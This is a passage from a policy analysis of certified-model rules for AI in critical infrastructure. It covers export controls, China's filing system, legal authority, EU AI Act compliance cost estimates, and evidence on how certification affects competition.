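The chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to computing power. Export controls already limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To comply, overseas data centres have to know who their customers are, which gives them a gatekeeping role much like the one Egan and Heim proposed for compute providers.

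The rule screens customers regardless of which models they run. A Chinese company that wanted to run a thoroughly tested medical model could be restricted, while an American company could use the same chips for an untested model. This makes sense as a way to slow Chinese AI development, but it would be a poor way to keep dangerous models off large computers, because they can come from any country.

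It does, however, require data centres to identify their customers and keep records that a regulator can examine, both of which a certified-model rule would also need. Once attestation works reliably across many chips, a government could require the same customers to supply an attestation of the model they were running. Until then, a customer's nationality is easier to check than its model, because a provider can consult company registers and contracts, although shell companies can still conceal the real customer.

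### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring approval for models themselves. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice, companies complete the filing before they release a chatbot. The regulator can order a company that breaks the rules to correct the problem, and can suspend the service in serious cases.

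China's cybersecurity standards committee set a numerical pass mark for the assessment in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). The EU AI Act has no such mark. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit stops a model from passing by refusing nearly everything.

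These tests mainly assess content, including political content, so they are of little use for judging whether a model would give safe advice to grid operators. But the system shows that a government can turn broad legal duties into a test with definite thresholds. Critics of Chinese censorship would add that choosing the test questions also means deciding what the public may ask.

The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese utility would not need a filing for an internal AI tool that advises its control-room staff. The measures also do not require government bodies to choose filed models. A ministry that opened a chatbot to the public could need a filing like any other provider, but it would not need one for its internal tools. Purchasing terms or official guidance could still direct agencies towards filed models, and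 the filing would then serve as a certificate for government use.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Resource | Gatekeeper | Criterion | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Early access to covered models | Developer and federal agencies | Classified cyber test for models; unpublished criteria for partners | None for declining |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | User's nationality, later also a list of organisations | Export-law penalties |
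| GPT-5.6 preview | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Government clearance of customers | None stated |
| House proposals | Federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure | Agencies, contractors and operators | Chinese origin | None until adopted |
| New York order | Utility operations | None | None, as it only requires reports | No loss of access for any model |
| Remote-access chip rule | Advanced chips in overseas data centres | Data-centre company | Customer's nationality | Export-law penalties |
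| China's filing system | Release of AI services to the public | Internet regulator | Security assessment and filing | Correction orders and suspension |

Most of the criteria concern people, companies or countries. Officials can compile a list of approved organisations in days, whereas China needed a technical standard before it could test models consistently. The EU has spent years on its standards and has finished only one. A government that wanted to restrict AI in infrastructure quickly would probably start with customers or countries, as the United States did, even if its real concern was the models' safety.

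China is the only case in the table with published test thresholds that a developer's model must meet before release, but its rules do not cover internal use in infrastructure. New York addresses infrastructure directly but imposes no restrictions. No government in these cases combines published test thresholds with a focus on infrastructure.

The American episodes show that a government can persuade or compel a developer to withdraw a closed model within hours, and that the developer can restore it to a named list of customers two weeks later. They do not show whether the withdrawals made anyone safer. Even if no attacker used Fable 5's flaw during the 18 days the model was offline, attackers may have had no interest in the flaw or may have used another model. To estimate the effect, an investigator would need to compare many restricted models with similar ones that stayed available.

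The Anthropic case is especially hard to generalise from because the company was already in a legal dispute with the Defense Department. The government might have been responding to the jailbreak, that dispute or both. News outlets are also more likely to report conflict. If another developer let the government test a model for 30 days and then released it on schedule, outsiders might never hear of it. Counting published disputes would therefore make government testing look more disruptive than it usually is. These cases are more useful for finding ways a rule can fail, such as relying on a gatekeeper that cannot check whether the criterion is met.

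### Legal authority in the United States

The Commerce Department controlled Anthropic's models through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department often sends such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but that a restriction covering every foreign national was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and one covering exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

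Both require an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be controlling. A model's weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. Particular dangerous answers might also count if they contain information needed to build something the rules already control. Ordinary access to the model, which is what the letter restricted, is the most doubtful of the three.

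Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops the objection by noting that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that runs on a computer, and export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

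Past practice also supports the critics. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it. The November chip rule looks safer on this point because it requires a licence for the chip, a physical product that export law plainly covers.

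No court has ruled on whether the restriction was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported the company's argument that the government had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A short restriction can therefore do considerable damage and end before a judge rules on it, leaving the government free to rely on the same legal theory again.

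Export law would be an awkward basis for a certified-model rule because it does not cover an American utility that runs an American model domestically. It also generally excludes published software, which would exempt many open-weight models, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The institute discusses a more direct way to restrict computing power, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president allocate scarce materials and services. In theory, the government could allocate chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions. No administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War, and the institute considers such an aggressive use unlikely. The act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

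The institute concludes that a comprehensive licensing regime would need new legislation. Just Security, analyzing the June order, goes further and predicts that courts would immediately block a permit system without a plausible basis in statute. This objection is strong against a general rule that every advanced model needs approval, but weaker against a rule for one industry that already has a regulator. New York's commission is reviewing AI under the utilities' existing duty to provide safe and reliable service. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act provides for mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system, including on cybersecurity. That section might allow a requirement to use certified models in control rooms, but it would not cover water systems or payment networks.

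Even a clear statute could face a constitutional challenge. A developer might argue that publishing a model or its answers is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that requiring approval first is a prior restraint, which courts treat with great suspicion. *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) is a partial precedent. In that case, a panel of federal appeals judges struck down licensing for exports of encryption source code, but the court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding. The judges relied on the fact that programmers use source code to communicate ideas. That is harder to argue for a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read.

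An infrastructure rule is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a rule about release, because it limits what a utility may connect to its circuit breakers but leaves the developer free to publish the same model to everyone else. A computing-power rule is harder to defend, especially if it prevents a developer from training a model at all, because the developer could then argue that the government had blocked the speech before it existed.

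Procedure would matter under either version. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censorship board to decide promptly and allow quick review by a judge. A developer or utility that lost a certificate could also claim a right to notice and a hearing under the Fifth Amendment. In an emergency, the government can often act first and hold the hearing afterwards. A statute could let a certifier suspend a dangerous model at once if the certifier gave written reasons and the developer could challenge the suspension before an independent judge within days.

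## Cost estimates: what certification would cost

Even a rule that survives in court costs money, and the costs fall on four groups. Most published estimates cover only the developers.

| Who pays | What for | Available figures |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or supplier | Quality management, documentation, testing, assessment fees | Many, nearly all forecasts |
| Infrastructure operator | Inventory, certificate checks, human oversight, replacing models | No separate estimates |
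| Compute provider | Verifying which models customers run | No direct estimates |
| State | Supervising certifiers and gatekeepers | Budgets of comparable agencies |

### The study behind most of the numbers

Most European figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote it before the Commission had proposed the AI Act, so they estimated the cost of requirements set out in an earlier policy paper. For an average AI system worth 170,000 euros, they listed the work each requirement would create and valued staff time at 32 euros an hour. The total came to 29,277 euros a year, or 17% of the system's value. After they allowed for work that firms would do anyway, it fell to 18,629 euros, or 11%, by 2025. Experts at the study's own workshop thought the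 hourly wage was too low.

Certification costs extra. The researchers estimated that an outside examination of a single product would cost 16,800 to 23,000 euros. A second procedure starts with the company's quality management system and gives a much higher range, 193,000 to 330,050 euros. People often quote this range as the price of setting up such a system, but the set-up is less than half of it:

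| Item | Cost in euros |
|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | 80,100–160,100 |
| Outside audit of that system | 32,550–65,100 |
| Setting up an information security system | 30,000 |
| Outside audit of the security system | 32,550 |
| Staff training and general documentation | 4,800 |
| Documentation for one product | 10,000–30,000 |
| Outside review of that documentation | 3,000–7,500 |
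| **Total** | **193,000–330,050** |

These figures are for a firm with 100 employees, one product and no existing quality system. A firm that only has to upgrade an existing one would pay 117,750 to 174,800 euros. The numbers come largely from one Philips expert's experience with medical devices, though six of the 11 workshop participants who answered a survey found them the most realistic.

The researchers add 71,400 euros a year for staying compliant, of which 62,400 pays for a full-time employee. They include this cost for both kinds of firm, even though they write that a firm with an existing system would already be doing that employee's work. Such a firm might pay only the remaining 9,000 euros, for a yearly audit.

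The final law also lets suppliers of infrastructure AI assess themselves, which removes the two outside audits and the outside review that the researchers priced. Without them, the range falls to between 124,900 and 224,900 euros. The difference, roughly 68,000 to 105,000 euros, is a fair first guess at how much a certified-model rule would add to costs by requiring an outside certifier.

### The dispute over 400,000 euros

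The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposed Act, drew much higher figures from the same study. Its report, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller, 2021), put the cost to a small firm at up to 400,000 euros for one high-risk product. For a firm with a turnover of 10 million euros, that would be about 40% of its profits.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) called these figures exaggerated. CEPS was right about the 31 billion euros. The study's high-growth forecast for 2021 to 2025 adds up to 31.3 billion only if the law covers every AI system in Europe and no firm already does any of the required work. The researchers assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk. Under that assumption, and after subtracting the work firms already do, the five-year total is about 2.4 billion euros, excluding assessment fees. The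 10% was a guess, made before anyone knew the final list of high-risk uses.

Mueller's 400,000 euros is easier to defend. CEPS suggested that Mueller had simply added a year's maintenance to the top of the range for set-up costs, but the study contains the same calculation, which gives a first-year cost of 264,400 to 401,450 euros for a firm without a quality system. The actual disagreement was over how many firms lack one. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* reports that Commission staff thought most AI companies already had such systems, so including the cost would be "misleading". An established maker of grid equipment probably does have one, but a start-up selling a control-room adviser is less likely to. The study mentions many software companies that had to certify a quality system for the first time under the medical device rules.

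The choice of method can matter even more than the assumptions. In *The AI Act* (2022), Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues estimated the cost of compliance for an imaginary firm with 150 employees and 23.2 million euros in revenue. When they treated the cost as a fixed share of the market value of the firm's AI, as the Commission's study does, the estimate was 3.98 million euros. Basing the estimate on the firm's research and development spending instead gave 611,000 euros, and adding up the software and staff time it would need gave 301,200 euros. With help from publicly funded support centres, the last figure fell to 229,444 euros.

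### Newer figures and who produced them

The German AI Association's *Study on European AI Standards* (2025) draws on interviews with 23 European AI providers, including the defence company Helsing and the model developer Mistral. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, by the industry lobbyist Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), cites the study's figures as 300,000 euros a year in operating costs, more than 200,000 for certification and 100,000 for personnel. These figures are largely expectations, because the rules did not yet apply and the standards were unfinished when the providers were interviewed.

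Kilian (2025) sits on the association's board and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. These interests conflict, since the association's members want cheaper compliance while a testing company gains from compulsory tests. Twenty-three leading providers are also too few and too unusual to represent the small firms that would sell software to a water company.

Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that a firm with 50 workers would pay 320,000 to 600,000 euros initially, then up to 150,000 a year. Bonefeld-Dahl cites the Commission's 2021 study for the lower figure, but that is about the top of the study's range for a firm of this size, 216,000 to 319,000 euros. The upper figure equals the sum of the three German numbers. If it was calculated that way, it includes a yearly operating cost in the initial cost.

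The official figures have also moved upwards, though with little detail. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that the Commission originally put the maximum cost to a company at 10,000 euros. Commission staff have since acknowledged that several early estimates may be too low. The Commission expected its proposed amendments to save businesses up to 429.5 million euros a year. More than half of that would come from dropping a duty to teach staff about AI, and between 68 and 204 million from applying the high-risk rules later. None of these figures is a new estimate of the cost per system.

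KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI association, instead reports accounts from its members. One mid-sized industrial AI company said it spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without improving its product, and a small legal technology firm counted about a thousand pages of relevant rules. The association calls these cases representative, but two accounts are too few to establish that. They do, however, describe money and time already spent.

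The cost looks small for the largest developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that evaluations, documentation and quality management for a general-purpose model would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build it. The estimate assumes San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months, and a second outside evaluation after the model fails the first. It is based on a draft of the law, and the percentages are low mainly because building such a model is so expensive. A company that adapts the finished model for control rooms would pay for its own assessment from a much smaller budget.

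### What a certifier charges

BSI, a British certification company, charges 2,390 euros a day to assess a quality management system, according to its *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025). In October 2025 it was still seeking approval as a notified body. If an assessment took ten days, it would cost 23,900 euros. A supplier that updated its model six times a year, with another ten days of assessment for each update, would pay 143,400 euros a year.

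That rate is for auditing the organisation, but a model update would mostly require a review of the technical documentation, and perhaps of the data and the model. BSI charges 4,356 euros a day for this work, with a minimum of three days.

| Assumed assessment | Each update | Six updates a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days at the quality-system rate | €23,900 | €143,400 |
| Ten days at the documentation rate | €43,560 | €261,360 |
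| Three days at the documentation rate | €13,068 | €78,408 |

BSI gives smaller companies discounts of 10% to 20%. It also charges application and annual fees, plus 1,088 euros to reissue a certificate. If only two of the six updates were substantial modifications needing a ten-day review, and the other four needed only a reissued certificate, the bill would be about 91,000 euros instead of 261,360. If the rule treated every update as a substantial modification, a developer with the 36 configurations described earlier would need 432 assessments a year, which would cost 10.3 million euros even at the lower daily rate.

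The price list also allows a rare check on the 2021 forecasts, whose fee estimates now look low. The researchers assumed 1,550 euros a day for auditing a quality system, and BSI charges 54% more. They expected the outside review of one product to cost at most 7,500 euros, but BSI's three-day minimum comes to 13,068 euros. Other certifiers may be cheaper, and fees are only part of the total cost.

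### One system or twenty

A supplier can spread the cost of a quality system over everything it sells. If the whole 330,000 euros were a fixed cost, a firm with twenty systems would pay 16,500 euros for each, while a firm with one would pay the full amount.

The real gap is narrower, because every system needs its own documentation and review. Let $F$ be the cost of the company-wide work, $v$ the cost of assessing one system and $n$ the number of systems. The cost per system is

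$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

At the top of the study's range, $F$ is 292,550 euros and $v$ is 37,500 euros. A firm with one system pays 330,050 euros, and a firm with twenty pays about 52,100 euros for each. The smaller firm's cost per system is still more than six times the larger firm's, which could affect which firms stay in the market.

### Operators, compute providers and the state

The Commission's researchers deliberately did not separate the costs of companies that build AI from those of companies that use it, assuming that developers would pass costs on to their customers. Under their high-growth forecast, the law would cost water and electricity suppliers 224 million euros in 2025 if it covered all AI. If it covered only high-risk systems, and these were 10% of the suppliers' AI systems, the cost would be about 22 million euros across the EU. That figure excludes assessment fees and depends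 on rough guesses about how much AI each industry uses.

For a single utility, the most useful cost estimate is probably the one for human oversight. The researchers put it at 7,764 euros a year per system, mostly for a tenth of a data scientist's time. At that rate, a utility with twenty AI systems would spend about 155,000 euros a year on oversight, excluding the cost of compiling an inventory and checking certificates. A small water company may have only two or three systems, but it would struggle to hire a data scientist for about a fifth of full-time hours.

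Compute providers would have to pay for attestation and for staff to investigate doubtful customers. Protected hardware slowed models by less than 7% in the benchmarks cited for the KNOX prototype, so a provider that spends 100 million euros a year on computing might need up to roughly 7 million euros of extra capacity if all its customers newly adopted this protection. Investigations would be cheaper. In the earlier example, a traffic check flagged 590 of 10,000 jobs, and examining them would cost about 57,000 euros at three hours each and the study's rate of 32 euros an hour.

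The state's costs depend on whether it supervises private certifiers or does the testing itself. The 2021 study lists the budgets of existing EU bodies as a guide. The cybersecurity agency ENISA, which prepares certification schemes, had 16.9 million euros in 2019. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates applications to sell medicines, had 869 employees and 358.1 million euros in 2020. About 86% of the medicines agency's money comes from fees and charges, so an AI agency funded the same way would cost taxpayers much less than its full budget. Those fees would already be included in developers' costs, so adding the agency's full budget to those costs would count the fees twice.

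### Waiting for a certificate

None of these sums includes the cost of waiting. The Commission's researchers acknowledged that delayed market entry is a major cost but did not estimate it. If 50 utilities are waiting for the same AI adviser to be certified, and it would save each of them 20,000 euros a month, a six-month delay costs them 6 million euros in total, about 250 times the price of the ten-day assessment. Each additional utility that waits adds to the cost of delay but not to the assessment fee. However, if the adviser turns out to be unsafe, the delay has also protected all the utilities that were waiting.

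Providers also have little time to prepare. Kilian reports that they need at least 12 months to apply new standards and expected to have about six. The July amendment gave them longer, but the remaining standards needed to appear by the beginning of December 2026 to leave a full year before the infrastructure rules start, and most were still missing in October.

Assessors are scarce as well. When it proposed the amendment, the European Commission warned that delays in approving assessors could significantly raise costs for businesses and public authorities. Medical devices are a discouraging precedent. Experts consulted for the 2021 study said that notified bodies did not offer examinations of individual software products, partly because they lacked the expertise. A certifier with ten assessors, each working 200 days a year, could complete 200 ten-day assessments. The developer with 432 assessments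 a year would need the full capacity of more than two such certifiers. FedRAMP's old backlog shows that such shortages can delay even a well-known government programme.

Some suppliers will give up instead. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production line kept stopping at night because animals set off its safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, looked at what the AI Act would require and abandoned the project. It lost a useful product, but the camera was a reasonable candidate for outside checks because mistaking a person for an animal could have killed someone. As the 2021 study notes, total compliance spending falls when firms avoid regulated products, so a rule can look cheaper because it has driven suppliers away.

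### The cost of acting late

A government that waits to restrict equipment may have to pay to remove what operators have already installed. The best-documented example is the US programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress had initially provided only $1.9 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC could therefore allot carriers only about 39.5% of their approved costs at first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). Congress authorised a loan for the rest in December 2024, which the FCC has since repaid by auctioning radio spectrum.

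The work has been slow. By mid-June 2026, more than six years after the law passed, smaller carriers had certified that they had removed all the equipment in 53 of 126 projects. Besides the lack of money, they reported supply delays, labour shortages and bad weather. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May, so the $5 billion is still mostly an estimate. The figure also overstates the cost of acting late, because carriers would eventually have replaced some of the equipment anyway and had saved money when they first bought it.

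Replacing an AI model could be far cheaper than replacing equipment on a mast. If a utility's software can work with several models, an engineer may be able to switch in a day. Utilities also change models often, so a ban might only bring forward a replacement they had already planned.

Testing the replacement model could make the switch expensive. Suppose a utility uses one model in 12 tools and needs 15 working days to retest each. At the study's wage and 7.5 hours a day, that costs 43,200 euros. If the tools have to be validated separately in four grid areas, as the specialists on Khuhro's panel would advise, it costs 172,800 euros. If the banned model had been fine-tuned on the utility's own records, the replacement would need the same training. Someone would also first have to find every supplier's product that contained the banned model. If no certified alternative existed, the utility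 would also have to pay people to do the work in the meantime.

### What the spending would prevent

Whether certification is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents, which none of these estimates measures. If certifying a model costs 330,000 euros and a serious failure would cost 50 million, certification pays for itself when it lowers the chance of that failure by at least 0.66 percentage points. A reduction that large may be too much to expect for a model whose suggestions engineers always check, but it is much more plausible for one that operates circuit breakers by itself.

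Official evidence will take time. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) schedules an evaluation of the AI Act for 2029, little more than a year after the infrastructure rules begin to apply. Serious failures are rare enough that a year of accident records would show little. Authorities could learn more by recording what each supplier spends and which faults assessors find before its system goes into use.

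## Market studies: what certification does to competition

Certification costs more per system for a firm with few systems, so a rule that has little effect on large suppliers could drive small ones out of the market. But a certificate can also help a small firm by giving utilities a reason to trust a supplier they do not know. Economists have studied both effects in other markets. The EU's duties for AI in infrastructure do not start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on competition among suppliers of grid software.

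### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm may welcome a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, show why with an industry that has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If a rule makes it more expensive for the small firms to serve each customer, they supply less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If its output stays the same, this happens when

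$$\frac{\Delta AC_D}{\Delta MC_F} < \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\varepsilon}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_s}}$$

Here $\Delta AC_D$ is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, $\Delta MC_F$ is the increase in the small firms' cost of serving one more customer, and $\sigma$ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_s$ measure how strongly customers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price.

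Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_s$ is 1. The right-hand side is then about 0.44. If the rule adds 100 euros to the small firms' cost per customer, the price rises by about 44 euros, and the dominant firm profits as long as its own cost per customer rises by less than that.

Salop and Scheffman mention that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Using a standard this way is easier than selling at a loss to drive rivals out, because the firm does not have to lose money first and can profit even if its rivals survive.

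However, certification is mostly a fixed cost, so it adds little to the cost of serving one more customer. It helps an incumbent mainly by making rivals leave or stay out. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, studies this strategy and the range of costs over which it is profitable. Suppose certification costs every supplier 250,000 euros a year. A rival that earns 200,000 euros a year before this fee will leave, and the incumbent may earn more than the fee from that rival's customers. If the rival earns 300,000 euros instead, it will stay, and the incumbent will have paid the fee without gaining any customers from it. An incumbent therefore gains from a demanding standard only if the standard removes enough rivals. This gives regulators a reason to check the standards that large developers help to write, although those developers also know the most about testing models.

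### A certificate as proof of quality

The best evidence that certificates can help unknown sellers comes from eBay. In *Market structure, reputation, and the value of quality certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus compared near-identical listings on eBay's UK site that differed in their sellers' certification status. The "top rated seller" badge increased demand most in crowded categories where few other sellers had one. They also found that the badge helped sellers with short track records more. A start-up competing with a famous AI company would hope for the same effect.

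A stricter badge can also attract better sellers. In 2009 eBay replaced its old seller badge with one that was harder to earn. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) compared 400 product categories, some of which lost a much larger share of their badged sellers than others. In categories with larger losses, more new sellers entered for about six months, and the average quality of new sellers rose and stayed higher. A rough calculation puts the gain to consumers at about 2%. eBay changed its search rankings at the same time, but the results were similar after the study adjusted for this.

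Entry increased among the best and the worst sellers. The best gained because the new badge was more impressive, and the worst gained because buyers grouped them with decent sellers who had lost their badges. Mid-quality sellers had less reason to enter.

In both studies the badge was optional, and sellers without one could keep trading. Under a certified-model rule, a supplier that fails cannot sell to the utility. The certificate also stops setting its holder apart once every competitor has one, though the utility can still use it to confirm that an unknown supplier passed the same tests as a famous one. A certifier could preserve more of the signal by awarding a higher grade to models that exceed the minimum.

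A small supplier gains overall only if the certificate brings in enough new customers to cover its cost. If the certificate costs 200,000 euros and each new customer adds 30,000 euros in profit, the supplier needs seven to recover the fee. That is plausible in a market of 200 utilities, but if only 20 water companies could use the product, the supplier would have to win more than a third of them.

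### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, let researchers study a costly digital rule that applied to firms of all sizes. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from mid-2016 to late 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect. Most had few users, and together they held about 3.3% of the market.

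The fall in new apps was more serious. Entry fell by 47.2%, and total use of the apps launched after the law, relative to the size of the market, fell by 45.3%. Because use fell almost as much as entry, the missing apps would probably have been about as popular, on average, as the ones that appeared. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, they would have dropped the weakest ideas and use would have fallen much less. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. They use the number of user ratings to measure use and, in the main version of their model, remove apps at random.

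The law may not have caused the existing apps to disappear. In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out that Google was clearing out old and low-quality apps in the same year, and that Apple's store had no similar drop. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day about two months before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues found that apps requesting sensitive permissions were about twice as likely as others to leave within a quarter, but Google was also removing apps for privacy failings, so either the law or Google's removals could explain this. Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either, because 42.1% of apps from EU developers left within a year, which is within the range of 37.7% to 50% for six countries outside the EU.

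The evidence that the law reduced entry is stronger. New apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. Google's clean-up cannot explain that fall, but a maturing app market might. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably discouraged new apps, but without a control group nobody can say how much of the 47.2% fall it caused.

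The GDPR also lets developers launch an app without approval and risk a fine later. A certified-model rule would impose its cost before the first sale, so it might discourage entry more. But many apps are hobby projects, which even a modest cost can stop. Companies that sell software to power utilities might be deterred less, because they already expect to spend months on contracts and security checks.

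The finding that success is unpredictable may carry over best to AI certification. A regulator cannot assume that AI suppliers kept out by certification would have sold poor or unwanted products.

### Websites that kept the biggest suppliers

The same law affected which suppliers businesses chose. Websites rely on outside companies for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

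In the market as a whole, both changes had disappeared by the end of the year. In advertising, where regulators were paying most attention, concentration rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% above its original level at the end of 2018.

The immediate drop is unlikely to be a coincidence, because three-quarters of it happened within two days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret. Websites' use of suppliers had been growing for more than a decade and might have kept growing without the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided it was safe to bring suppliers back. Under steady enforcement, the higher concentration might have lasted longer. Johnson and colleagues measured market shares but not prices, so their study cannot show whether customers paid more.

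The study is relevant to AI because the websites chose suppliers under legal risk, as utilities would. Nobody had certified the small suppliers, and a website that used one could be liable for its mistakes, so a well-known company may have looked safer. Asking visitors for consent made no difference to concentration, which suggests that the websites' own choices caused it. A certificate that utilities could rely on might weaken this preference for well-known companies, while making utilities responsible for their models' safety without such a certificate could strengthen it.

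### Medical devices and the wait for certification

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is a much closer comparison, since most devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body before they can be sold. It replaced looser certification rules in May 2021, but devices certified under those rules have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to switch.

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 53 certifiers for devices and diagnostic tests. By the end of 2025, they had received 31,101 applications for medical devices. They had issued 11,359 certificates for quality management systems and 5,802 for products, and had refused 944 applications. The gap between applications and certificates does not reliably measure the backlog, because the total includes withdrawn applications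 and requests to change existing certificates.

Certification is slow. In a European Commission survey from August 2025, 60% of certifiers took 13 to 18 months to approve a quality system together with a product, and 29% took 19 to 24 months, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*.

Manufacturers also cause some of the delay. In the same survey, they had the file for an average of 58% of the time, which would be a little over ten months of an 18-month certification. In the Austrian institute's survey, 48 of 52 certifiers reported that manufacturers ask to submit technical files late, and 46 of those 48 said that this disrupts their schedules. The extended deadlines may have encouraged manufacturers to wait. Hiring more assessors would therefore solve only part of the problem, and an AI certifier should also tell suppliers early and clearly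 what a complete application contains.

Several surveys found that companies had withdrawn products:

- More than half of device companies had cut their product ranges and 17% had stopped making devices, according to a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission that RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* describes.
- Among 35 makers of medical software, eight had discontinued a product, six had cancelled a launch and ten were at least considering closing, as *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* reports.
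- In an industry survey, 53% of respondents had cut research projects over five years because of the new rules, according to VDGH's *MDR und IVDR bremsen Innovationen*. VDGH represents German makers of diagnostic tests.

These figures come from companies' own accounts of why they acted, and companies that dislike a rule have a reason to blame it and to answer surveys about it. The regulation also took effect during the pandemic, which disrupted the industry in other ways. Software makers are the closest of these groups to AI suppliers, but 35 firms are too few for a precise estimate. However, the Commission's own evaluation reached similar conclusions, finding persistent shortages, especially of niche and innovative devices, and problems for competition, especially for small firms, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*. In December 2025 the Commission proposed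 changes to make certification cheaper and more predictable, as Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* (2025) explains.

Large companies withdrew products too. *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* reports that DePuy, Stryker and Integra, three major American manufacturers, have stopped selling their thumb, wrist and radial head (elbow) implants in Europe. They could afford certification, but few patients need these implants, so the cost per sale was high. An AI rule could have the same effect on models for unusual purposes. A large developer might certify its general control-room adviser and drop the version for small island grids.

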